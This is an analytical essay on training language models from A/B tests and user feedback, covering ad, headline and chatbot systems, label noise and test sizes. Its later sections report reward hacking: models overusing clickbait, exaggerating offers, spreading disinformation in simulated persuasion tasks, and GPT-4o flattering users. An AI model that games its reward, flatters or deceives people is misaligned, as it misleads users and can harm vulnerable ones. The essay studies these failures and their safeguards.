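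Advertisers also used more versions of their advertisements when they had AdLlama. The average over the ten weeks rose 18.5%, from 16.8 to 19.9, while the number of separate advertisements stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. But Meta's delivery system also had more versions to choose from, so some of the rise in CTR may have come from the wider choice and not from better writing.

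### How a weak reward model can raise the average

Meta's reward model was right 57% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. Jung and An reported higher accuracy on Upworthy headlines, but they kept only pairs with a clear winner. Meta's pairs included texts that performed almost equally well, so some of the labels were due to chance, and even a perfect judge of advertisements would have got many of the pairs wrong.

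A weak judge can still be useful if it has many drafts to choose from. Suppose that the click rates of all the drafts a model could write for one advertisement follow a bell curve, and so do the reward model's scores. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two, which is 0 if the scores are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. The probability $q$ that the scores rank two random drafts correctly is then

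$$q=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If a company always uses the draft with the highest score out of $N$, the average gain in CTR is

$$\text{gain}=\rho\, s\, m_N$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the click rates, and $m_N$ is the average value of the largest of $N$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. If $s$ is 20% of the average click rate, the gains are as follows.

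| Drafts to choose from | $m_N$ | Average gain in CTR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.9% |

The match with Meta's result in the middle row is a coincidence, because the 20% spread is an assumption. With a spread of 10%, every gain would be half as large. Still, the calculation shows that an accuracy of 57% is compatible with a gain of several per cent. The reward model will often score a worse draft higher for any single advertisement, but a slight tendency to favour better drafts produces an overall gain across the 640,000 versions in Meta's experiment.

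PPO makes whole types of high-scoring text more likely, which has a similar effect to choosing from many drafts every time the model generates text. Advertisers and the delivery system then select again from the model's outputs, and can discard some of its failures.

The calculation also assumes that the correlation is the same for every draft. It may be much lower for the drafts with the highest scores, because few of the human-written texts in the training data resemble them. The last row of the table is therefore the least reliable. The reward model's mistakes cancel out over many advertisements only if they differ from one advertisement to the next. If it overrates the same phrase every time, PPO will train the language model to use that phrase in every advertisement, and adding more advertisements won't cancel out the mistake.

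### What Meta's test leaves open

Meta compared AdLlama only with the imitation model it was trained from, so the test doesn't show that clicks are a better source of training data than paid annotators. A model trained on annotators' preferences between advertisements might have gained just as much, or nothing. The experiment also didn't test simpler uses of the click data, such as keeping the imitation model and using best-of-N sampling with the reward model, as Nextdoor did, or fine-tuning the model to imitate the winning texts.

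AdLlama was also trained in a single round on old records, so it never learned from the results of its own advertisements. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future version should. Such a model could pick up new trends and try kinds of text that no advertiser had written. The training also didn't account for which texts advertisers would choose. A text that would attract many clicks is useless if no advertiser wants to run it, so the researchers propose weighting each text's CTR by the probability that an advertiser will select it.

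AdLlama increased the number of clicks per advertiser without changing the number of impressions. Jiang and colleagues call this a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they did not report purchases. Their conclusion follows only if the additional people who click are about as likely to buy as the other people who click. A text that makes an offer sound better than it is could raise clicks without raising sales.

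The researchers expect the method to work wherever a company can measure performance. For example, a model could learn from the share of problems it resolves in customer support, or from students' test scores in online teaching. They tested neither use. A support conversation has many turns, and a student's score depends on many things besides a single explanation, so a gain on short advertisements is weak evidence about general assistants.

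### Live tests of product titles

Alibaba has since run some of the comparisons that are missing from Meta's study. CTOP, the product-title system of Chen and colleagues, learns from tests that show the competing titles with equal probability. In the first attempt, the researchers had an open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, write several titles for each product, tested them online, and used 50,000 of the resulting pairs for DPO. This attempt failed, as the trained model's titles beat the human-written ones on only 42.1% of products.

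Chen and colleagues blame noise in the click data, but the drafts were also poor. A test can only identify the best of the texts it compares, and few of these were worth learning from. When the model wrote one title per product, 41.0% of its titles beat the human-written ones, but when it wrote more, the titles became repetitive and the share fell as low as 25.9%.

For the next attempt, the researchers collected successful titles with notes on how each one worked. For each of 200,000 products, the system looked up five suitable examples and wrote a title in the style of each. Alibaba tested these million titles for two weeks on 5% of the platform's traffic, with a parallel group to check the results. About half beat the human-written titles, and the test produced 500,000 preference pairs. The researchers then compared five ways of producing titles on a million other products, again for two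 weeks.

| How the model produced its titles | Products on which its title beat the human-written one | Change in CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 41.0% | −9.8% |
| Imitating the style of one successful title | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Fine-tuning on each product's best title | 52.3% | +0.9% |
| Standard DPO | 56.0% | +3.5% |
| DPO with weighted pairs | 60.2% | +4.8% |

All five used the same base model, so the table shows more clearly than Meta's test what the click data contributed. Without click data, the titles were at best slightly worse than those people had written. Imitating the winning titles brought a small improvement. DPO, which also learns from the losing titles, brought a much larger one from the same experiment. Standard DPO had failed in the first attempt but succeeded in this one, for which Alibaba had collected ten times as many pairs and much better drafts. The results don't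 show which of these changes mattered more.

Alibaba has used the system on its full traffic since late 2024, where it raised CTR by 1.1% and revenue per thousand impressions by 1.0% over human-written titles. These gains are far smaller than the 4.8% in the test, perhaps partly because the wider deployment covered several kinds of advertising space. The smaller gains are more relevant to a company deciding whether such training is worthwhile.

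CTOP's training pairs came from one randomised comparison, and a second measured the finished model. The "online feedback" in the paper's title refers to clicks from live traffic, not to continuous learning from those clicks. The published training used a single two-week test.

### Training on predicted clicks

The Chinese search company Baidu has trained two newer systems using a model that predicts how people will respond. One of them, *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), writes search advertisements and is trained to increase conversions, such as purchases, which Meta had left out. Its main reward is the predicted click-through conversion rate (CTCVR), the share of impressions that lead to a click and then a conversion. Because conversions are rare, a test needs time to collect enough of them, whereas a predictor can score every draft immediately.

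RELATE's algorithm, GRPO, resembles PPO but compares drafts with one another. The model writes five texts for the same search and advertisement, and each text $i$ receives a total reward $r_i$. Its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}$$

Training makes the model more likely to write texts with a positive advantage and less likely to write the others. Comparing texts within the group removes the effect of the product's general appeal, much as comparing them within one A/B test does. But the rewards are still predictions, and no reader has seen any of the five texts.

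The total reward also covers length, format, relevance, factual correctness and compliance with advertising rules, and the system penalises overused phrases. An experiment with different sets of rewards shows why. With rewards for length and format only, the model's predicted conversion rate after 150 training steps was 0.13%. Adding the conversion reward raised it to 0.45%, but the score for correctness, relevance and compliance fell from 0.88 to 0.66, and the score for diversity from 0.48 to 0.21. With all the rewards in place, both scores were above 0.93, but the predicted conversion rate fell by more than half, to 0.20%.

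In a test on live traffic, RELATE's CTCVR was 9.2% higher than that of an older production model. A newer model, fine-tuned on selected advertisements that included many with high click rates, had beaten the older one by 5.3%, so RELATE's advantage over the newer model is about 3.7%. The 3.7% figure is a better estimate of what reinforcement learning added, because RELATE and the newer model both started from a Qwen3-8B model and were trained with some information about clicks.

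Baidu's other system writes the longer descriptions under the titles of search advertisements. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACTOR*, train it with a click predictor that learns from Baidu's search advertising logs. Each day they train the previous day's predictor further on new clicks, because searchers' interests change quickly. This brings the system closer to live feedback than AdLlama or CTOP, though it writes the descriptions in advance and stores them.

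Two other reward models apply written rules to each draft. One checks whether the text contains knowledge relevant to the search, and the other checks whether the advertiser's page supports its claims. The writing model can then revise its draft using their feedback. In one example, it wrote that an electric piano came with free shipping, then removed the claim after feedback that the seller's page did not mention it. On average, the last revision raised the share of texts that passed the check against the advertiser's page from 80% to 87%, and lowered the predicted CTR from 12.5% to 12.4%. Some earlier drafts had been attractive because they exaggerated the offer.

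Baidu's click predictor gives a clicked advertisement a higher score than an unclicked one in more than 70% of cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 57% for Meta's reward model, which had to pick between two wordings of the same advertisement. Baidu's predictor can also score well because some searches and products attract more clicks than others, so its accuracy on wording alone may be much lower.

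The logs don't come from a randomised experiment either. For each search, Baidu's system ranks the available combinations of titles, descriptions and pictures and shows the one it expects to work best for that user. A description may therefore have a high CTR because the system showed it to people who were likely to click anyway. INTERACTOR's offline evaluation can't reveal this error because it measures attractiveness with a larger predictor trained in the same way. By that measure, INTERACTOR reached 12.4%, while Alibaba's CTOP method, which had not trained on Baidu's predictor, reached 7.8%. INTERACTOR's training on the predictor may explain more of this difference than any greater appeal to users.

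Baidu ran its randomised test only after training the model. The test covered more than 140,000 advertisers and 60 million impressions, and Wei and colleagues report a 0.74% rise in advertising revenue, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13% to 1.40%. The share of descriptions that human evaluators gave the top grade also rose by 7 percentage points. Baidu has used the system for most of its traffic since late May 2026. Baidu appears to have trained its previous production model on the same kinds of reward, including predicted clicks. If so, the test measured the benefit of letting the model revise its drafts, and the value of the click predictor remains untested.

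## What do models learn when they are trained to win the test?

Random assignment ensures that a difference in clicks comes from the texts and not from the visitors or the day. A model trained on the result can still pick up habits its developers didn't want. The test compares whole texts, so it doesn't show why the winner got more clicks. A click is also a stand-in for something the company values more, such as a satisfied reader or a sale. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises the measured score in ways that don't serve the company's actual goal.

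Visitors to a news site click before they see the article, so a headline that promises too much gets as much credit as one that describes the article well. Better experiments don't solve this, because the exaggeration caused the click. With cleaner labels, a model would only learn more precisely which exaggerations get clicks.

Models learn the effects of individual features from test results. In Jung and An's evaluation pairs, headlines with a question mark tended to lose to headlines without one. Before training on pairs, the small open model favoured questions when asked which headline a reader would click. Afterwards, it avoided them almost exactly as much as real readers had. The training corrected the model's mistake but didn't show why the questions did badly. Upworthy's editors may have used them for weaker angles on a story, or readers may have grown tired of them. A model that writes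 headlines could learn from the same data to avoid questions altogether, even where one would work well.

### How a small advantage becomes a habit

Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025), in *Why it Works*, studied how this kind of training changes the headlines a model writes. The latest version of their paper, *From What Works to Why It Works*, has newer figures, based on 23,437 tested headlines. Standard fine-tuning on the test results raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%, increased hyperbole and narrowed the vocabulary. In slides about the project, Sudhir reports that standard DPO made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common. The model overused its five most frequent words, and words outside the 500 most common almost disappeared.

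The word "shocking" needs only a modest advantage to spread this far. Suppose that headlines with the word beat otherwise equal headlines in 61.5% of comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a score advantage $\delta$ of about 0.47. If $p$ is the share of headlines with the word before training and $p'$ the share afterwards, the formula for the best possible DPO model gives

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\delta/\beta}$$

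With $\beta=0.1$, the last factor is 110, which raises the share of headlines using "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. The 61.5% and the beta are assumptions, and real training doesn't reach the theoretical optimum. But the calculation shows that the model could end up using the word in almost half its headlines even if every label were correct. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, describe clickbait in general as the result of taking legitimate ways of attracting readers too far.

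The advantage may also vanish once many headlines use the word. Upworthy's tests measured the appeal of "shocking" on a site where most headlines didn't use it. If nearly half the headlines on a page did, readers might stop responding to the word or stop visiting the site. A test of a few headlines for one article can't detect this. Jiang and colleagues mention a similar concern about Facebook, where users' experience depends partly on the variety of advertisements, which the click rate of a single advertisement doesn't reflect.

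### Training with explanations

Wang, Sudhir and Zhou try to fix this by giving the model reasons as well as results. First, a reasoning model generates hypotheses about why the winners won in a small batch of preference pairs. One might be that a good headline leaves a gap in the reader's knowledge, focuses on a person or includes details that matter to the audience. Some of these hypotheses will be wrong, so the researchers check whether each one improves the generated headlines across the whole training set. They then search for the combination that works best and add it to the model's input during fine-tuning. They aim to control the direction in which training changes the model, which beta can't do.

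Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines in 38% of cases, preferred those from standard fine-tuning in 31.5%, and favoured neither in 30.5%. When they did choose between the two methods, they chose the new one about 55% of the time, a clear but modest advantage. The method also reduced clickbait, hyperbole and the loss of vocabulary, although the researchers had not targeted any of these. They tried several alternatives, including hypotheses from human experts and a direct penalty for clickbait, but none improved every measure at once. The new method helped most when there was little training data.

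Ye and colleagues found that people's opinions of headlines are a poor guide to click rates, so the evaluators' preference doesn't show that these headlines would get more clicks. A publisher may still prefer headlines that people like to ones they merely click, but then it is no longer training the model only to win the test.

The explanations can also repeat the problem they are meant to solve. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes an automated system that looked for reasons headlines win. One of its hypotheses was that words such as "secret" and "shocking" help because they make readers curious. A model that applied this hypothesis would use "shocking" more often. The hypothesis may be true of clicks, in which case testing it on more click data wouldn't rule it out.

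A hypothesis that holds for new audiences is less likely to be a coincidence in the training data. *Words That Work*, an earlier project, generated hypotheses from more than 32,000 headline tests and then tried some of them on 1,600 other A/B tests and over 5,000 social media posts.

### When the reward model is wrong about clicks

After too much training, Meta's AdLlama failed in a different way, by writing repetitive or irrelevant advertisements. PPO reliably raised the reward model's scores, but people are unlikely to click on such advertisements more often. The language model had probably learned to write texts that the reward model overrated, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. The KL and length penalties did not prevent it.

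Jiang and colleagues therefore chose a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training, from before the quality declined. Their second reward model helped them find it, because two reward models trained on different pairs make different accidental mistakes. If the first model's scores keep rising after the second's stop rising, the language model has probably begun to exploit mistakes that only the first one makes. The two models can still share mistakes, because both learned from clicks on Facebook advertisements. The researchers also had people do a small comparison, which could reveal some of these shared mistakes.

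A live A/B test can also detect over-optimisation, since readers are unlikely to click on irrelevant text. But a misleading advertisement that people click on would do well in the same test. The final test of AdLlama is therefore good evidence against over-optimisation, but little evidence about whether the advertisements were misleading.

### A chatbot that sent its love

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can respond to a message with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used these hearts to train the chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the researchers built a training set of a million responses in which 10% had one. They trained a reward model on this set to predict which responses would get a heart. They then trained the chatbot further using this reward and two others, for helpfulness and safety, with a KL penalty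 to limit how far the chatbot could change.

Meta then ran a live A/B test of three versions of the chatbot, each of which received at least a million prompts. Users gave 9.7% more hearts to a version trained with a small weight on the heart reward, and 28% more to a version with three times that weight. The chatbot's tone also became more "bubbly". When the training went too far, it kept ending its responses with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

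People often used a heart to end a pleasant conversation, so the reward model had probably seen many farewells with hearts that the farewells had not caused. But the chatbot's new behaviour could also have led users to give real hearts, which the A/B test would have counted as a success.

The heart reward also conflicted with the other two. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model gave low scores even to proper refusals of dangerous requests. Filtering the training data hardly helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward instead. The chatbot's helpfulness and safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased.

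### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used feedback from users in training the April 2025 update to GPT-4o and in deciding to release it. The company later withdrew the update because it flattered users.

The update combined the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's account includes no comparison of the update with and without the rating reward, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

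The positive A/B tests came later and did not train the model. Most of OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The expert testers did not explicitly warn of sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI decided that the testers' impressions were not enough to stop a release that users seemed to like.

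The A/B test was poorly suited to discovering this problem because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A test that measures the same thing as the reward can confirm that the training worked, but not show that the reward was a bad choice.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions within days of the release, then began restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

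Longer-term figures might not have helped. People may return to a chatbot because it is useful, but also because it always agrees with them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, managers overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

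The Decoder reports that the investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI's chief executive was already receiving worrying emails in March, so the April update can't explain all of these cases. The count also doesn't establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused. But such harms are rare and serious, and the average rating in a small test is unlikely to reveal them.

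Meta's chatbot and GPT-4o learned from reactions that users chose to give, not from A/B test results. Such reactions carry selection effects that a randomised test would avoid. But randomising the responses would not have made people less fond of flattery, so an assistant trained on A/B tests of the same ratings could well learn to flatter too.

### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried to measure how much harm comes with training for approval. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated the audiences by playing 20 people with different biographies, who read two messages, commented on them and chose one.

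The researchers then fine-tuned each model to imitate the messages that most of the audience had chosen. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They used GPT-4o, a larger model, to check the new messages for false or harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus 50 percentage points.

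| Task and model | Gain | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

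In one sales pitch, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it put the death toll at 80 when the article said at least 78. The models made such mistakes even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which can make small changes look large. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing they report in the first row is about three more deceptive pitches out of 1,024, and the original model's rate varied by more than that between repeated checks. The last row is much stronger evidence, because the number of posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. In the fifth row, by contrast, Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate.

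In the second row, Qwen's sales pitches became slightly less honest but hardly more persuasive, so some of the harm may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from selecting the winners. A model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would have made a useful comparison.

How much harm the training causes depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education and income instead of by biographies. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populist language increased by almost a fifth on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

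The researchers also tested one of the trained models on people. They asked participants which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and participants chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. The gain in appeal therefore carried over to human readers, but the test did not show whether people reward false claims. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to reject invented facts. The simulated audience saw only the messages and could not check them, much like visitors in a headline test, who click before they can compare the headline with the article.

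### How far the safeguards help

Many companies add guardrail metrics to their A/B tests. These are outcomes that must not get worse while the main one improves. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports them next to the core metric in tests of recommendation systems. A news site could measure how many readers leave an article within a few seconds, which would expose many misleading headlines. But guardrails protect only against problems the company measures. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before the GPT-4o update, but the company still did not measure it in its release process.

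A company can also add these outcomes to the reward. In Baidu's RELATE, rewards for correctness and diversity restored the quality of the advertisements but cut the predicted conversion rate by more than half. The model may also learn to exploit the added rewards, so it is sensible to keep some measures out of training and use them only as checks. Meta's chatbot had separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, but an affectionate farewell is not unhelpful or unsafe enough for those rewards to prevent it.

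A stronger KL penalty limits every change, good or bad. In the earlier calculation, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 would limit the share of headlines with "shocking" to 1.8% instead of 43.7%. The same increase would restrain a useful feature with the same advantage in clicks just as much.

The penalty works better against failures that take the model far from normal text. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports a machine translation example in which a DPO model trained with a beta of 0.1 produced English translations about three times as long as they should have been, with a BLEU score of 7.2. With a beta of 0.2, the length was almost normal and the score rose to 20.8. The model with the overlong translations scored highest on BLEURT, another automatic measure of quality, so a developer who relied on BLEURT would have chosen the worst setting.

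In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a small penalty of this kind reduced a learned exploit from 42–55% of responses to less than 1% for almost every prompt, and larger penalties mainly reduced accuracy. The exploit was separate from the skill the researchers wanted, so the model could lose the exploit and keep the skill. Exaggeration in a headline is harder to remove because it is part of what attracts clicks.

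Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody has thought to measure, as OpenAI's testers did, but their doubts matter only if they can stop a release. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B tests look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some models earlier and to test for sycophancy before each release. Fortune (2025) reported that experts expected such targeted measures to bring small improvements, but thought a full solution would require substantial changes in how companies develop and train models.

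Reviewers also need to look at many headlines together. A single headline with the word "shocking" looks harmless, so someone who checks headlines one at a time may approve all of them. The overuse becomes obvious in a list of a hundred, or in a count of how often each word appears before and after training.

Review is easier when the learned strategy exists as readable text. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes an experiment that automatically optimised a model's written instructions instead of its parameters. Deleting the harmful instructions stopped the reward hacking. The hypotheses in Wang, Sudhir and Zhou's method are also readable, so an editor could delete the advice to use shocking words before training begins. The editor would still have to read the finished headlines, because the model also learns from the clicks.

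## How much traffic does a reliable training label cost?

The problems in the previous section can arise even when every label is correct. Many labels are also wrong because chance put the worse text ahead during the test. Researchers call these errors label noise. A company can reduce label noise by showing each text to more people, but it may not have enough users.

### How large a test has to be

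Before starting a test, a company can work out how many impressions each variant needs. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give the usual rule of thumb, which for clicks is

$$n=\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of impressions per variant, $p$ is the usual CTR, and $d$ is the smallest difference in CTR that the company wants to detect. A test of this size has a 5% chance of producing a significant result if the variants have the same CTR, and an 80% chance if their CTRs differ by $d$. The 80% figure is the test's statistical power.

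The number 16 follows from these two percentages. A measured difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. For it to pass this threshold 80% of the time, the true difference $d$ must be 0.84 standard errors larger than the threshold, or 2.8 in total. The standard error of the difference between two CTRs is $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. Setting $d$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives $n = 2\times 2.8^2\,p(1-p)/d^2$, where $2\times 2.8^2 = 15.7$, or roughly 16.

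Upworthy's average click-through rate was about 1.5%. A test would need about 105,000 impressions per headline to detect a headline that is 10% better, at 1.65%. Upworthy's headlines averaged 3,569 impressions, which gives 80% power only for relative differences of about 54%, such as 1.5% against 2.3%.

The last column of the table shows how often the truly better headline would come out ahead in a test of Upworthy's size. These figures and the other calculations in this section that use a CTR of 1.5% are illustrations, which treat every impression as independent and ignore differences between articles.

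| True difference in CTR | Impressions per headline for 80% power | Correct labels with 3,569 impressions per headline |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.5 million | 52% |
| 5% | 420,000 | 60% |
| 10% | 105,000 | 70% |
| 20% | 26,000 | 85% |
| 50% | 4,200 | 99% |

Upworthy could not have solved this by running longer tests. Giving 105,000 impressions to each of the 77,245 headlines it tested would have taken 8.1 billion impressions. Ye and colleagues report that the whole site had 2.35 billion impressions in that period, including those outside tests.

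Rarer outcomes take even more traffic to measure. If one click in fifty led to a purchase, detecting a 10% rise in purchases would take about 5.3 million impressions per variant, roughly 50 times as many as for clicks. This is why Meta trained AdLlama on clicks.

### How much texts usually differ

Most changes that companies test have small effects. Kohavi and his co-authors, several of whom have worked on large testing programmes, say that improvements are typically under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%. In thousands of experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing, the effect was rarely over 0.3%. The median improvement in another collection of 1,001 tests was 0.1%. At a click-through rate of 1.5%, a test would need about 117 million impressions per variant to detect a relative effect of 0.3%.

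A small test can show a much larger effect than bigger tests of the same change. An earlier study of 919 website visits reported that rounded buttons got 55% more clicks than square ones. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites, each with over two thousand times as many users. The increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and chance could explain all of them.

Headlines probably differ more than buttons do, because a headline is most of what a visitor sees before deciding whether to click. Jung and An found at least one pair with a significant difference in 67% of the 4,305 Upworthy tests in their evaluation period. If a test compared four equally good headlines, chance would produce such a pair only about a fifth of the time. Upworthy's habit of stopping tests early may have raised that chance rate, but probably not to 67%. At Upworthy's usual traffic and CTR, a difference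 has to be about 38% or more to be significant, so true differences of tens of per cent must have been fairly common.

This applies to headlines that editors deliberately made different from one another. Drafts from one language model may be much more alike, in which case labels from tests of the same size would be less reliable.

The effect of a single feature can also be small. Jung and An cite a finding by Peters and colleagues that numerals in headlines raised Upworthy's click rates by 5.2%. A single test would need about 390,000 impressions per headline to detect this effect, but researchers can detect it by combining thousands of smaller tests.

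### Why wrong labels limit measured accuracy

Suppose a reward model always picked the truly better of two headlines. If every pair differed by 10% and came from a test of Upworthy's size, the model would match the label only 70% of the time, because the other 30% of labels would be wrong. No model could reliably do better on new pairs of this kind.

A less than perfect model loses accuracy in the same way. Let $q$ be the share of correct labels and $a$ the probability that the model picks the truly better text. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels, its measured accuracy is

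$$aq+(1-a)(1-q)$$

The second term covers the pairs where the model and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. With $q=0.7$, a model that is right 80% of the time has a measured accuracy of only 62%.

AdLlama's reward model may therefore be more accurate than the measured 57%. At Meta's minimum of 2,000 impressions per text and a CTR of 3%, a pair whose true CTRs differ by 10% would get the correct label about 71% of the time. If every pair were like this, the reward model would pick the better text about 67% of the time, and the gains calculated from the 57% figure in an earlier section would be too low. Meta has not published how much the true CTRs of its texts differ, so the size of the correction is unknown.

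Evaluating only on pairs with a clear winner raises the highest accuracy a model can reach, but it also makes the task easier. Jung and An's best model was right on 87.4% of such pairs. It picked the winner from all the headlines in a group, including groups with no clear winner, 47.0% of the time, compared with 25.1% for guessing. Even a perfect model would miss some of these winners, because chance often determines which of several similar headlines comes first.

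Accuracy also varied among the clear pairs. A much smaller model, with 600 million parameters, judged 79.8% of pairs correctly in the third with the narrowest differences and 87.1% in the third with the widest. Wrong labels may explain part of this gap, but texts that differ less are also harder to judge.

Companies do not always record which of their results were significant. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) examined 336 website tests with a recorded winner, from the case library of an agency that helps companies increase sales. The difference between versions was not significant in 44% of them. Most of these labels may still be correct, since the leading version is more likely to be better, but a developer who trains on the winners alone cannot tell which results were close and which were decisive.

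The new version won about three quarters of the tests in that library. Dooskin says this is partly because agencies prefer to show their successes. A model that always picked the new version would look accurate on such data without having learned anything about web pages.

### What 10 million impressions can buy

A company with 10 million impressions could run 47 tests of two headlines, with 105,000 impressions per headline. If one headline in each test were truly 10% better, almost all 47 labels would be correct. The company could instead run 1,400 tests of Upworthy's size and get about 980 correct labels and 420 wrong ones.

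The larger set is usually more useful for training, because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose that exactly one headline in every pair has some feature, such as a person's name, and that this headline is truly better in 60% of pairs. In the 47 reliable pairs, headlines with the feature would win about 60% of the time, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. That is only 1.4 standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance. In the 1,400 noisy pairs, wrong labels would reduce their share of wins to 54%, but the standard error would be only 1.3 points. The result would then be 3 standard errors above 50%, which is much stronger evidence.

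A training label that is correct with probability $q$ is worth about $(2q-1)^2$ of a perfect one. If 70% of the labels are correct, each is worth about 16% of a perfect label.

| How the company uses 10 million impressions | Pairs | Correct labels | Worth in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large tests | 47 | almost 100% | 47 |
| Small tests, keeping only significant results | 114 | 92% | 80 |
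| Small tests, keeping all results | 1,400 | 70% | 220 |

The middle row shows the drawbacks of keeping only significant results. When the true difference is 10%, only about 8% of the small tests give a significant result, and one in twelve of those points the wrong way. Filtering would work somewhat better than this with real differences, because they vary and a filter would favour pairs with larger ones.

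Splitting the traffic into even smaller tests would add almost no value. The total would level off at the equivalent of about 240 perfect labels, while the company would have to write more and more headlines. The 1,400 small tests already need 2,800 headlines, compared with 94 for the large ones. Testing four headlines per article would produce 4,200 pairs from the same traffic, though some pairs would share a headline.

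The advantage of many small tests also depends on the errors being random. If a fault in the software favours one kind of headline, more tests will only repeat the mistake. The training method also matters, because a model that trains on the same pairs for too long can memorise the wrong labels instead of averaging them out.

At some point, more tests bring little further benefit. Jung and An trained a model on a quarter, a half and all of their 7,537 training groups of headlines, which represent about 28, 56 and 110 million impressions at Upworthy's average traffic. Accuracy on clear pairs rose from 77.8% to 84.5% with the first doubling of the data, but only to 86.5% with the second. Ye and colleagues found that a simpler model improved even more slowly, identifying the winning headline in 44% of tests after training on a fifth of the data and in 46% after training on 70%. A company whose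 gains have slowed this much may do better to give each test more traffic, but neither experiment varied the traffic per test, so they don't show when to switch.

Reliable labels matter more when a developer acts on individual results, for example by training a model to imitate only the winning text from each test. Evaluation needs many labels, even if each one is reliable. With 47 pairs, the standard error of a model's accuracy would be about 7 percentage points. Even with 2,892 pairs, Jung and An could reliably detect only differences of at least 1.65 points between two training methods.

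### Lost clicks and stale news

During a test, the company shows some people a worse text instead of the better one. In the test of the cartoon and older-brother headlines, Upworthy lost about 77 clicks by showing the second headline 4,080 times. The editors could not have avoided all of this loss, because they needed the test to find out which headline was better.

In the example with 10 million impressions, half the traffic goes to headlines that are 10% worse. The company loses about 7,500 clicks, or 5% of the total, whether it runs 47 large tests or 1,400 small ones. The number of clicks lost per reliable label grows as the difference between headlines shrinks, from about 160 for a 10% difference to about 315 for a 5% difference. The test for the smaller difference loses half as many clicks per impression but has to run four times as long.

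News publishers also have little time to test headlines because, as Ye and colleagues point out, most news articles go stale within a day or two. A long test may find the best headline when few people still want to read the article. The result is still useful for training, but the publisher has lost most of the benefit. Kohavi and colleagues ran their button experiments for six to sixteen weeks, which is too long for a headline test.

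Upworthy averaged about 2.8 million impressions a day and ran about 39 tests a day. If each test had compared four headlines with 105,000 impressions per headline, Upworthy could have run only six or seven tests a day, even if it had used all its impressions for testing.

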